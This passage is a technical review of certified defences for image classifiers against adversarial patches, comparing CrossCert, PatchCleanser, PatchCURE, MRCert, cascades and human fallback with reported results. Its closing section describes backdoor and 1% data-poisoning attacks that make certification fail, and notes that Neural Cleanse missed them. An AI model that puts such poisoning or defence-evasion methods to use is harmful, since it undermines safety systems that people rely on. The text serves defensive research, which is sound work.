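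Zhou and colleagues compared CrossCert with their own runs of PatchCensor and ViP. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For these results, both of CrossCert's defences use a vision transformer. "Recovery" is the share of images for which the label is right and no allowed attack can change it, whether or not the label comes with a warning.

| Dataset and patch size | Clean | Recovery | Unwavering | Detection | PatchCensor, detection | ViP, detection |
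|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.73 | 61.86 | 44.68 | 67.84 | 66.21 | 73.98 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.79 | 57.83 | 39.52 | 63.15 | 66.21 | 73.98 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 81.55 | 54.63 | 35.48 | 59.51 | 61.01 | 70.42 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 92.79 | 78.40 | 52.50 | 84.01 | 83.32 | 85.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 92.48 | 68.57 | 39.07 | 73.18 | 72.71 | 78.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 98.97 | 94.03 | 78.75 | 96.14 | 95.73 | 97.59 |
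| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.70 | 88.71 | 67.73 | 91.57 | 90.22 | 94.71 |

CrossCert detects about as well as PatchCensor and less well than ViP, but those two cannot give an unwavering guarantee for any image.

Unwavering accuracy is highest for the smallest patches, at 44.68%, 52.50% and 78.75%. The images counted under each guarantee in the table include those that meet the stronger ones, so subtracting the figures shows what an attacker could do to ImageNet images with a 2% patch.

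| Share of images | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|
| 39.5% | Neither a wrong label nor a warning |
| 18.3% | At most a warning about a right label |
| 5.3% | Perhaps a wrong label, but only with a warning |
| 18.6% | Perhaps a wrong label without a warning |
| 18.2% | The label is wrong before any attack |

PatchCleanser protects the label of the images in the second row, but adding the voting defence makes a warning possible because it does not certify the same label. Nearly a third of the images with a guaranteed right label fall into this group. The share was much larger with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, where PatchCleanser guaranteed the right label for 66.94% of images against a 0.4% patch, but only 14.29% were certifiably unwavering. Zhou and colleagues partly blame their training settings, which they had reused from CIFAR-10.

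Zhou and colleagues do not report how often CrossCert warns about clean images, but other figures give a rough range. CrossCert labels 81.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and the 39.5% that are certifiably unwavering never trigger a warning, so at most 42 in every 100 images get a false alarm on a correct label. A lower bound can be estimated from Smoothed ViT, which labels 73.2% correctly and whose training settings they used for their voting defence. If their version does about as well, then in every 100 images the two defences must disagree on at least 8 or 9 that CrossCert labels correctly. An operator would need to measure the actual rate before choosing CrossCert to reduce interruptions.

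Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images took about 41 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, or roughly three seconds per image. On average, PatchCleanser took 83.3% of the computing time, the voting defence 16.5% and the comparison 0.2%. In the later HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe CrossCert as much slower than other detection defences because it has to run two recovery defences. They measured false alarms in that paper but did not rerun CrossCert. They had not tested CrossCert against real attacks either, so nobody knows how many of the 18.6% an attacker could turn into wrong labels without a warning.

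### What a warning leaves open

Suppose CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label, "speed limit", with a warning because the voting defence's label is "stop". If the original was a stop sign that only the voting defence certified, an attack has changed PatchCleanser's label and "speed limit" is wrong. If it was a speed limit sign that only PatchCleanser certified, an attack has changed the vote and "speed limit" is right. It is also possible that there was no attack and one defence misclassified a clean sign. The warning is the same in all three cases. Switching to the voting defence's label after every warning would be no safer, because an attacker who can change only the vote could then choose the answer.

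A warning from the default exit is more specific because it shows that PatchCleanser could not have certified the original image, although the label may still be right and the image unaltered. CrossCert gives the same warning for both causes, but a system could report them separately without running the network again.

The absence of a warning is better evidence that a label is right here than in agreement checking, where all the labels without warnings might be wrong if an attacker alters every image. With CrossCert and a 2% patch on ImageNet, at least 39.5% of images keep the right label and get no warning, whatever the attacker does. At most 36.9% can get a wrong label and no warning, including those the defence gets wrong without an attack. So at least 52% of the labels without a warning are right, if the images resemble the test set. For CIFAR-10 with a 0.4% patch, the same calculation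 gives 95%.

These figures describe a collection of images and do not show which group a particular image belongs to. An image without a warning may be certifiably unwavering, or an attacker may have caused both defences to make the same mistake. Checking PatchCleanser's two-mask condition on the received image does not determine which is true. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a certified image is attacked so that the network's own label changes, the attacked version always fails that check, even though PatchCleanser still recovers the right label.

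## Certifying the image as it arrives

A received-image certificate shows that the classifier would have given the unaltered original the same label as the received image z, provided any attack stayed within the assumed set. The difficulty with patch attacks is finding a proof that still succeeds when z contains a patch.

### A check that attacked images can pass

Yatsura and colleagues proposed using patch-recovery defences in this way and illustrated the idea with their own defence, Demasked Smoothing, which labels every pixel of a scene. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes several masked copies, with each column visible in exactly one copy. One network fills in the hidden parts, a second labels the pixels, and the copies vote on each pixel. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can change at most two votes. If five copies all label a pixel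 "road", at least three will still do so after any attack.

Testing clean images against two independent patches gives an estimate of how many attacked images would qualify for a certificate. If no two patches can change a clean image's label, then adding a second patch to any one-patch version of that image cannot change the label either. Two patches can change four votes, so nine copies that vote unanimously are enough to keep the label.

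Constancy alone does not produce a certificate, because the run-time check must also detect it. Suppose one patch has changed two of the nine votes. A check that requires unanimity cannot certify this image, although the label is still safe. Counting the votes would certify it, because "road" leads by seven to two and another patch could at most narrow that lead to five to four.

An image is round-trip certified if the run-time check succeeds on the image and on every version of it that an attacker can make. An attacker can then neither change the image's label nor remove its certificate.

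On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, the two-patch test certified just 42% of pixels, counting only those labelled correctly, even for a patch covering 0.1% of the image. The voting also made the output much less accurate, with an average overlap between predicted and true regions of 19.7%, compared with 53.1% for the same network without the defence.

### Why PatchCleanser's condition fails

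PatchCleanser's two-mask condition refers to the true label, which a deployed system does not know, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with the network's label for the unmasked image. The run-time condition becomes

F(z ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = F(z) for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

They then prove what they call Property 1. If a clean image x meets this condition, and an attacker turns it into x′ with F(x′) ≠ F(x), then x′ does not meet it. The proof takes four steps:

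1. Some mask h hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ h and x ⊙ h are the same image.
2. Since x meets the condition, F(x ⊙ h) = F(x). This is the case where both masks are h.
3. Therefore F(x′ ⊙ h) = F(x), which differs from F(x′).
4. So x′ has a masked copy whose label differs from its unmasked label, and it fails the condition.

PatchCleanser can therefore certify an attacked version of a certified image only if the patch failed to change the network's own label. When PatchCleanser corrects a label that the patch changed, it cannot certify the correction. PatchCURE uses the same two-round masking and has the same limit.

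Defending against a second patch does not help. The two-patch version that Xiang and colleagues describe requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every combination of four masks. If it does, the defence returns the right label for every version of that image with up to two patches, so adding another patch to any one-patch version x′ does not change the label. But a check that compares the masked copies of x′ with F(x′) still fails, for the same reason as before.

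### Requiring only that masked copies agree

Property 1 depends on the comparison with the unmasked image, which PatchCleanser never uses to choose a label. The system could instead require only that all two-mask copies of z share some label w. This condition is a valid certificate. When it holds, PatchCleanser returns w for every image in A(z), because its proof works for any label, not only the true one.

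Under this rule, the system can certify some successfully attacked images. Suppose a patch makes the network label the unmasked image "cat", but masking any part of the image, even a part away from the patch, disrupts the attack and restores "dog". All the masked copies then agree, so the system can certify "dog" even though the network labels the unmasked image "cat".

An attacker can easily avoid this outcome. The copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the label "dog", so changing the label of any other copy breaks the agreement. An image would be round-trip certified under this rule only if no patch could change the label of any masked copy, including those in which the patch is fully visible. The network would have to resist the patch without help from the masks, and masking cannot prove that it does. Zhou and colleagues tested only the comparison with the unmasked label, so their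 results for PatchCURE do not show how often the weaker rule would succeed.

### Certificates from votes

Voting defences avoid the problem because their condition uses neither the true label nor the network's label for the whole image. They certify an image when the top label leads by more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is the largest number of pieces a patch can touch.

One patch can reduce the lead by at most 2Δ, so a clean image with a lead of more than 4Δ is round-trip certified. In the earlier example with 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide, Δ was 50. An image with 215 votes for "dog" and 5 for "cat" has a lead of 210. An attack can change the vote to 165 against 55, but the remaining lead of 110 is still enough for a certificate. If the clean vote is 160 to 50, an attack can reduce the lead to 10. "Dog" still wins, but the system can no longer prove that this prediction is safe.

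The drawback is that each vote relies on a narrow slice of the picture. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) reports that a vision transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.8% to 69.3% when it voted over 19-pixel strips. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

With the wider strips, a 32-pixel patch can touch 68 strips, so a round-trip certificate would need a lead of more than 272 votes, and there are only 224 votes in total. Although this setting is more accurate, there is no image whose attacked versions it can guarantee to certify under this condition.

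### MRCert's four cases

Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert, a masking defence, to certify attacked images without the loss of clean accuracy that voting causes. It chooses a label for the received image z by trying four cases in order:

1. **No mask needed.** If every two-mask copy of z has the label F(z), return F(z).
2. **One mask needed.** Otherwise, look for a mask m₁ such that adding any two further masks never changes the label of z ⊙ m₁. If there is one, return F(z ⊙ m₁).
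3. **Two masks needed.** Otherwise, look for two different masks such that adding any two further masks never changes the label. If there is such a pair, return the label under that pair.
4. **Raw prediction.** Otherwise, return F(z), the network's label for the unmasked image.

The same mask may appear more than once in a combination, so each test also covers copies with fewer masks.

Suppose a picture of a dog has a patch that only mask A hides. The patch makes the network output "cat" for the whole image and for the copies under B, C and D. The no-mask case fails because the network labels the copy under A "dog". If the network still outputs "dog" when any two masks are added to A, the one-mask case returns "dog".

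MRCert then certifies the label if either of two conditions holds. The first is meant for unaltered images:

F(z ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃) = F(z) for every m₁, m₂ and m₃ in M.

The second is meant for images that already contain a patch. It requires some mask m₁ in M such that

F(z ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃ ⊙ m₄) = F(z ⊙ m₁) for every m₂, m₃ and m₄ in M.

The second condition avoids Property 1 because it does not refer to F(z). It also allows the masked copies to disagree, as long as all copies with one particular mask get the same label. An attacked image can meet this condition because the attacker has no control over copies in which the patch is hidden.

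Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of the certificate ties each condition to the case that produced the label, but their theorem accepts either condition, whichever case produced the label. An operator should follow the theorem. A patch might change one three-mask copy but none of the two-mask copies, so that the no-mask case returns the label. The first condition then fails, but the second may still hold with the mask that covers the patch.

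### Why it takes four masks

To certify z, MRCert has to show that the label stays the same on every image made by adding one patch to z. If z already contains a patch, some of those images contain two.

Suppose z meets the second condition with mask a, and w is the label under that mask. Let z′ be any image made by adding one patch to z, and let h be a mask that hides the difference between them. Any copy of z′ under both a and h is identical to the corresponding copy of z. By the condition, it has the label w, even with up to two more masks added.

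Each of the first three cases checks its candidate label by adding every possible pair of masks, which includes a and h together:

- The no-mask case checks the copy under a and h, so it can only return w.
- The one-mask case checks its candidate mask together with a and h, so it can only return w.
- The two-mask case checks its candidate pair together with a and h, four masks in all, so it can only return w.

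If a and h are different, the pair satisfies the two-mask case. If they are the same, that mask satisfies the one-mask case. Either way, MRCert returns w for every z′ and never reaches the raw prediction.

If the one-mask case added only one more mask, as PatchCleanser's second round does, an attacker with two patches could defeat it. The candidate mask might hide neither patch and the extra mask only one, so the other patch could keep all the labels the same.

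A clean image x is round-trip certified if the network gives it the label F(x) under every combination of four masks, because every attacked version then meets the second condition, with m₁ as the mask that hides the patch. PatchCleanser requires the same condition on a clean image to withstand two patches. MRCert improves on PatchCleanser because it can also recognise the safe label on the attacked image.

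Two harmful patches that fit under one mask lead to the one-mask case, just as a single patch does. The cases therefore don't always show how many harmful patches an image contains, even if the original was round-trip certified, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as a way to tell.

### When MRCert returns the raw prediction

The two-mask case is there mainly for the proof, because it preserves the label when someone adds a patch to an image that already has one. MRCert does not certify a received image whose label comes from that case or from the raw prediction.

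The raw prediction is the weakest fallback label in MRCert. It comes from the undefended network, and the labels of the masked copies have failed to match it. If the image was attacked, the raw prediction may be the label that the attacker trained the patch to produce. A clean image can also reach this case if its object is easy to hide, and the raw label is then often right. The missing certificate does not distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but if the system reports that it is missing, the user knows that the label has no guarantee.

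### Tests on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images from each of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran the attack from 80 random starts per image, with 150 steps each, and kept the most harmful patch. The attack targeted the network that MRCert and PatchCURE shared, not their masking rules.

The last column below shows how often MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for patched images that the network mislabelled. All images were 224 pixels wide.

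| Images and patch width | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy of PatchCURE | Accuracy of MRCert | Network errors that MRCert corrected and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 14.6% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 0.0% | 62.2% | 49.0% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 54.6% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 88.1% |
| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 0.0% | 98.0% | 95.2% | 80.2% |
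| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 67.2% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0.8% | 91.0% | 82.4% | 46.6% |

PatchCURE's figure in the last column is zero in every row. With 16-pixel patches, it certified 12.8% of the 500 ImageNet images, but the network had labelled all of these correctly despite the patch.

The 35.1% is a share of the 427 images, out of 500, that the network mislabelled. MRCert corrected and certified about 150 of them, which is 30% of the full set. With 32-pixel patches, the network mislabelled every image, so the 24.8% is a share of all 500. On CIFAR-10, the certified share is higher for the larger patch because the groups of mislabelled images differ. With a 16-pixel patch, the network mislabelled only 164 images, and these were probably the hardest to protect.

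MRCert was less accurate than PatchCURE on the attacked images in every test. The gap was about 5 percentage points on ImageNet with the smaller patch and 13 with the larger one. PatchCURE assumes that the received image contains at most one patch, so it can correct a label after adding one mask, while MRCert requires agreement under two. If no mask or pair of masks passes, MRCert also returns the network's raw label, which was usually wrong on these attacked images. An operator who wants the right label and doesn't need a certificate would do better with PatchCURE.

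### How many images are round-trip certified

The attack tried to change the network's label, not to remove MRCert's certificate. An attacker who targeted the certificate could look for a patch position where the masks that hide the patch also hide too much of the object. Zhou and colleagues calculated the round-trip figures on the full test sets. These shares count only correct labels and hold against any attack with one patch of the stated size. The voting defence in the comparison comes from CrossCert and uses the run-time check that Yatsura and colleagues proposed.

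| Images and patch width | PatchCURE, certified | Voting, certified | Voting, round-trip | MRCert, certified | MRCert, round-trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 63.5% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 53.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 97.2% | 91.3% | 80.5% | 95.7% | 87.4% |
| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 93.7% | 87.6% | 57.3% | 89.6% | 66.7% |
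| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 90.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 86.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 80.9% | 68.6% | 28.6% | 67.4% | 28.2% |

MRCert's round-trip figures are higher than the voting defence's in every row except the last, where the two are nearly equal. Its main advantage is clean accuracy, which was 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 71.4% for voting and about 81.5% for PatchCURE.

The sharp fall between the two patch sizes follows from how much the masks hide. PatchCURE's network has 14 columns, and each mask must cover every column that the patch can touch. A 16-pixel patch can touch two columns, so four masks can hide eight of the 14. A 32-pixel patch can touch three, so four masks can hide 12, and the network may have to recognise the object from two narrow strips. With a 48-pixel patch, four masks can hide the whole image. Zhou and colleagues confirm that neither PatchCURE nor the voting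 defence can certify any image against two patches of that size, and MRCert's round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's two-patch condition.

Better training could raise these figures. Zhou and colleagues trained the network on images with one or two masks, but MRCert's certificates require correct labels under three or four. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) shows that such a mismatch can greatly reduce certified accuracy. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes two signs. Training on pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre of the sign, raised one network's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Nobody has reported the same experiment with four masks.

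### Computing time

A certificate has to arrive in time to be useful, and *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that certifying inputs at run time requires a very efficient method. PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks form 666 distinct combinations of up to two masks and 66,711 of up to four. MRCert reduces the work per combination by using PatchCURE's network.

Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 ImageNet test images, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That may be acceptable for sorting uploaded photographs, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 34 metres in that time.

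### What the system can tell its user

When MRCert certifies a label against 32-pixel patches, the certificate means that if someone altered the image only within one square of up to 32 pixels, the unaltered image would have received the same label. It does not mean that the label is correct or that the image is unaltered.

MRCert returns the right label with this statement for 39.5% of unaltered ImageNet images. PatchCURE's check could support the same statement for 53.4%, so it would reassure more users when nobody is attacking. But an attacker can remove PatchCURE's certificate by changing the network's own label, and the test attack did this on every ImageNet image that the network would otherwise have labelled correctly.

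With MRCert, 15.6% of ImageNet images keep both the right label and the certificate under any allowed attack. For another 23.9%, the right label is guaranteed, but an attacker may be able to remove the certificate. When there is no certificate, the system can report only that it has no guarantee for this label.

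## Handing uncertified inputs to another model or a person

Lorenz and colleagues group fallback procedures by what the operator gives up when a system hands over an image it cannot certify. A simpler model or a hand-written rule always returns an answer, but often a less reliable one. A human reviewer keeps the answers reliable but costs much more per image. A car that stops gives no answer.

Let a be the share of images that go to the fallback. The system's average usefulness u and cost c per image are then

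u = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback

c = c_model + a·c_fallback.

The main model runs on every image, so the cost of the fallback is added to the cost of the main model. An operator can estimate a from a test set, but an attacker may be able to raise it later. An attack may also lower u_fallback, particularly if the fallback is an undefended model.

### An accurate model behind a certified one

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine two networks. The certification network is small, and its training makes proofs likely to succeed. The core network is an ordinary large one, more accurate on clean images but without any guarantee. A selector S decides which of them labels the image:

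F(x) = F_cert(x) if S(x) = 1, and F_core(x) if S(x) = 0.

The selector can be a separate network that predicts whether an image is easy to certify, or a rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the certification network spreads its probability over the classes. Under the entropy rule, the core network handles the image if the entropy is above a threshold θ, and the certification network handles it otherwise.

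If the system used the simpler rule of trying the certification network first and passing the image to the core network whenever the certificate fails, an attacker could change its answer. Suppose the certification network provably answers "cat" for every image within 0.5 of the original, and an attacker moves the image by 0.4. The network still answers "cat", but its certificate for a distance of 0.5 can now fail. If it does, and the attacker's change also makes the core network answer "dog", the system answers "dog".

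Müller and colleagues require proof that the certification network's label is constant over the perturbation set and that the selector chooses that network throughout the set. The core network needs no proof, because the guarantee covers only images that provably never reach it. In the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, the developers recommend against trying to certify the core network, since it is usually too large and isn't trained for certification.

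On CIFAR-10, the combination reached a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% against changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a single certified network with 67.70% clean accuracy and 52.65% certified accuracy. The combination classifies far more clean images correctly, but its certified accuracy is about half as high.

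### Smoothing the selector

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, apply the same idea to randomized smoothing and call the result ACES. The noisy copies now vote on two things: the class, and which network should answer. If p_A is the lower bound on the leading class's share and p_S the lower bound on the share that selects the certification network, the certified radius is

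R = σΦ⁻¹(min(p_A, p_S)).

With σ = 0.5, a class share of 95% would by itself give a radius of 0.82. If only 70% of the copies select the certification network, the radius falls to 0.26, because a larger attack might send the image to the core network. Each bound may fail with probability α/2, which keeps the total error rate at α.

ACES returns the core network's label with a radius of zero if the vote clearly selects that network. If the vote has no clear winner, but the certification network has a clear majority label and the core network predicts the same one, ACES returns that label, also with a radius of zero. In the remaining cases it abstains. A system that displays the radius therefore shows its user which labels have no guarantee.

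The threshold θ controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Horváth and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. In the table, certified accuracy is for attacks of up to 1.0, and the fourth column is the difference between the second and third.

| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct labels without a guarantee | Images that provably stay with the certification network |
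|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 62.8% |
| 1 (smoothed network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 15.0% | 100.0% |

Compared with the smoothed network alone, ACES at θ = 0.1 gains 22.8 percentage points of clean accuracy and loses 14.0 points of certified accuracy. Suppose attackers alter some of the images and cause a wrong label on every altered image that has no guarantee. ACES still labels more images correctly overall than the smoothed network does, as long as attackers alter fewer than about 62% of them. This overall accuracy is less reassuring if attackers alter only the images that matter, such as stop signs. At this setting, ACES gives more than half of all images a correct label without a guarantee, and most of those labels come from an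 undefended network.

ACES takes little more computation than ordinary smoothing, because the core network processes the image once while the smoothed networks process up to 100,000 noisy copies. The operator can also change θ without retraining. The entropy rule worked better than a separate selection network for ACES, although Müller and colleagues found the reverse for certificates that do not rely on sampling.

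### Why a cascade of certified models is unsound

Passing an uncertified image to a second certified model looks safer than passing it to an undefended one. A cascade runs several certified models in a fixed order and returns the label of the first whose certificate succeeds, or the last model's label if none succeeds. The cascade marks its answer as certified whenever any model certifies it, so each extra model seems to raise certified accuracy.

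Mangal and colleagues prove that this certificate can be false even when every model's own certificate is true. Suppose each model certifies its labels for changes of up to 0.5, and an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 0.4.

| | Original picture | Picture moved by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | dog, uncertified | dog, certified |
| Model 2 | cat, certified | cat, uncertified |
| Cascade | cat, certified | dog, certified |

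Model 2 does label every picture within 0.5 of the original "cat", and model 1 does label every picture within 0.5 of the moved picture "dog". But the cascade's label depends on which certificate succeeds first, and neither proof covers that. An uncertified selector leaves the same gap, but the result here is worse because the wrong label comes with a certificate. A user who relied on that certificate would wrongly conclude that the cascade would also have labelled the unaltered picture "dog".

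An attacker can also look for a nearby image that no model certifies and that the last model gets wrong. The cascade then returns the wrong label without a certificate. A user who can see that the certificate is missing has some protection, but the claim that no small change could alter the original label was still false.

Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades of two to seven models each, which Eric Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. The table shows six of them. The fourth column gives the share of correct, supposedly certified labels that the attack changed without exceeding the stated limit.

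| Images and attack limit | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Certificates shown to be false | Cascade accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% of the brightness range per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 30% of the brightness range per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance of 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
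| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness steps per pixel | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps per pixel | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 0.14 | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

In the first row, the cascade's claimed guarantee covered 0.79 percentage points more images than the best single model's, but the attack reduced the cascade's accuracy to 11.17%. The way Wong and colleagues trained the models probably explains much of this drop. They trained each later model only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so it may do badly on images that the first model handles well. An attacker only has to alter such an image so that the first model can no longer certify it, and the cascade then passes it to a model that was not trained on images like it.

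Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade under attack is almost always less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best single model, but their results show this in seven of 15 tests, all on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades stayed a few points above the single model's certified accuracy. A stronger attack might remove that lead, since one attack's failure doesn't prove that others will fail. On one MNIST cascade, using the real certifier in the attack instead of a faster substitute lowered accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

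### Voting and agreement as repairs

The repair that Mangal and colleagues propose is a vote among all the models. The label with the most votes wins, and the ensemble certifies it only if

(certified votes for the winner) > (all uncertified votes) + (certified votes for any other label).

An ensemble can certify a label if the label would still win after every uncertified vote moved to its strongest rival, since certified votes cannot change within the attack limit. Suppose four of five models answer "cat", three of them with a certificate, and the fifth certifies "dog". If the uncertified vote moved to "dog", "cat" would still win three to two, so the ensemble can certify "cat". If only two of the "cat" votes had certificates, "dog" could win three to two, and the ensemble would not certify the label.

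Mangal and colleagues never got a higher certified accuracy from voting than from the best single model, although this is possible in principle. For example, three models that each certify half of a test set can together certify three quarters of it, if two of the three succeed on each of those images. With equal votes, the models from the first MNIST cascade certified 0.01% of images, because they rarely succeed on the same ones. When the researchers instead learned how much each vote should count, nearly all the weight usually went to one model. Models they trained independently were too similar for voting to help.

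An operator who can accept abstentions could instead return a label only if all the models give that label and at least one of them certifies it. Mangal and colleagues did not test this rule. Under it, an attack can turn a returned label into an abstention but not into a different label. If a model certifies "cat" for an image, it must also answer "cat" for every image within the attack limit, so the models cannot all answer "dog" for any of those images. Models trained like those of Wong and colleagues would probably disagree too often for this rule to be useful, but independently trained models might do better.

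### What to show the person who takes over

When a person takes over, the system can show its uncertified label, show it with a warning, or withhold it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared these displays in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using a model that defers to a person when it is likely to be wrong. They asked 198 people, recruited online, whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which the model had deferred, 20 with each display.

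| What the person saw with the image | Corresponding output of a certified defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58.4% |
| A note that the model had deferred | Abstention | 61.9% |
| The model's label | Silent fallback label | about 56.5% |
| The label and the note | Label with a warning | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The note alone worked best, perhaps because it led people to expect a difficult image and look more carefully, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

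Showing the label without the note raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct label had less room to help. At those rates, showing the label this way helps overall only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time. The model was below that threshold both on the images the researchers chose, where they set its accuracy at exactly 50%, and across all the images it deferred on, where it was right 57.7% of the time.

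Uncertified labels can fall below that threshold too. PatchCleanser is right on about 58% of the clean ImageNet images it cannot certify. If people reacted to those labels as they did to the wildlife labels, showing them without a warning would do slightly more harm than good, even without an attack. Bondi and colleagues warn against assuming that their results carry over to other images, tasks or levels of expertise, although two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the note.

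The case for withholding the model's label from a person is stronger when there may be an attacker, because the attacker may have chosen the label. People followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own answer. A small perturbation leaves a stop sign just as easy to read, so a wrong label might persuade few people. A wrong label might persuade more people when a patch covers part of the sign, because the patch can cause the wrong label and also makes the sign harder to read.

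However, withholding a label has its own effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have several at once. The clinicians first treated three patients without help. For six more, they saw either all of a model's predictions or only some. Where a prediction was withheld, they saw a message that the model was deferring to them.

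On the diagnoses where the model was usually wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without help and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who read that the model had deferred left out necessary treatments more often than they had without help, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They did so even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

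The same effect could lead inspectors at a baggage checkpoint to search a bag less carefully because the system had reported nothing about it. Neither study included attacked images or certificates, so this risk still needs testing.

Jabbour and colleagues also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A certified defence could not withhold predictions as accurately, because a failed certificate is much weaker evidence of an error.

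Researchers often estimate how well a model and a person will do together by combining the model's answers with answers people gave working alone. Both studies found that people answer differently once they know a model has declined to answer. To get a realistic value for u_fallback, operators need to measure it with the display people will use.

### When an attacker fills the fallback

Operators usually hire enough reviewers for the number of images that the model hands over in tests. The wildlife model hands over about 1%, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take people at most three hours a month to check. Checking every image would take 302 hours. If an attacker could make a similar system hand over everything, its reviewers would have about a hundred times the expected work.

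An attacker can make certification fail by altering only the image, moving it close enough to a decision boundary. Lorenz and colleagues show that an attacker who can influence training may do much more. In one setting, the attacker adds poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the training data. In another, the attacker supplies the trained network, as an outside contractor might. In both settings, the network has a backdoor that hardly affects its test results but often makes certification fail when the attacker adds a small mark to an image.

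The table gives the share of marked images that the system could certify. These shares include certified labels that are wrong.

| Images | Attacker's access | Training method | Normal network | Attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% poisoned data | Ordinary | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| MNIST | 1% poisoned data | On attacked images | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Traffic signs | 1% poisoned data | Ordinary | 47.3% | 13.1% |
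| Traffic signs | 1% poisoned data | On attacked images | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Traffic signs | 1% poisoned data | For certification | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| MNIST | Control of training | Chosen by the attacker | 94.8% | 0.0% |

In their abstract, Lorenz and colleagues attribute a fall of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoned data, but in their results that fall is in the last row, where the attacker controlled training. With poisoned data alone, the largest fall in the main comparison was 77 points, and they found one of about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate test.

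The network in the last row still labelled 98.6% of marked images correctly. Every image would go to the fallback, which would create extra work for the operator and improve accuracy very little, if at all.

The poisoned data barely reduced the share of images certified by some networks trained for certification on MNIST. For the largest changes tested, the share fell from 94.8% to 93.6%. But most of those certificates were for wrong labels, because networks trained this way labelled an average of only 8.8% of marked images correctly.

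The researchers tried three existing defences against tampering. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on trusted images and then retrains it. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked images. Neural Cleanse and a method for detecting "trojan" networks found nothing wrong. Both look for signs that a network favours a particular wrong class, which this attack does not require.

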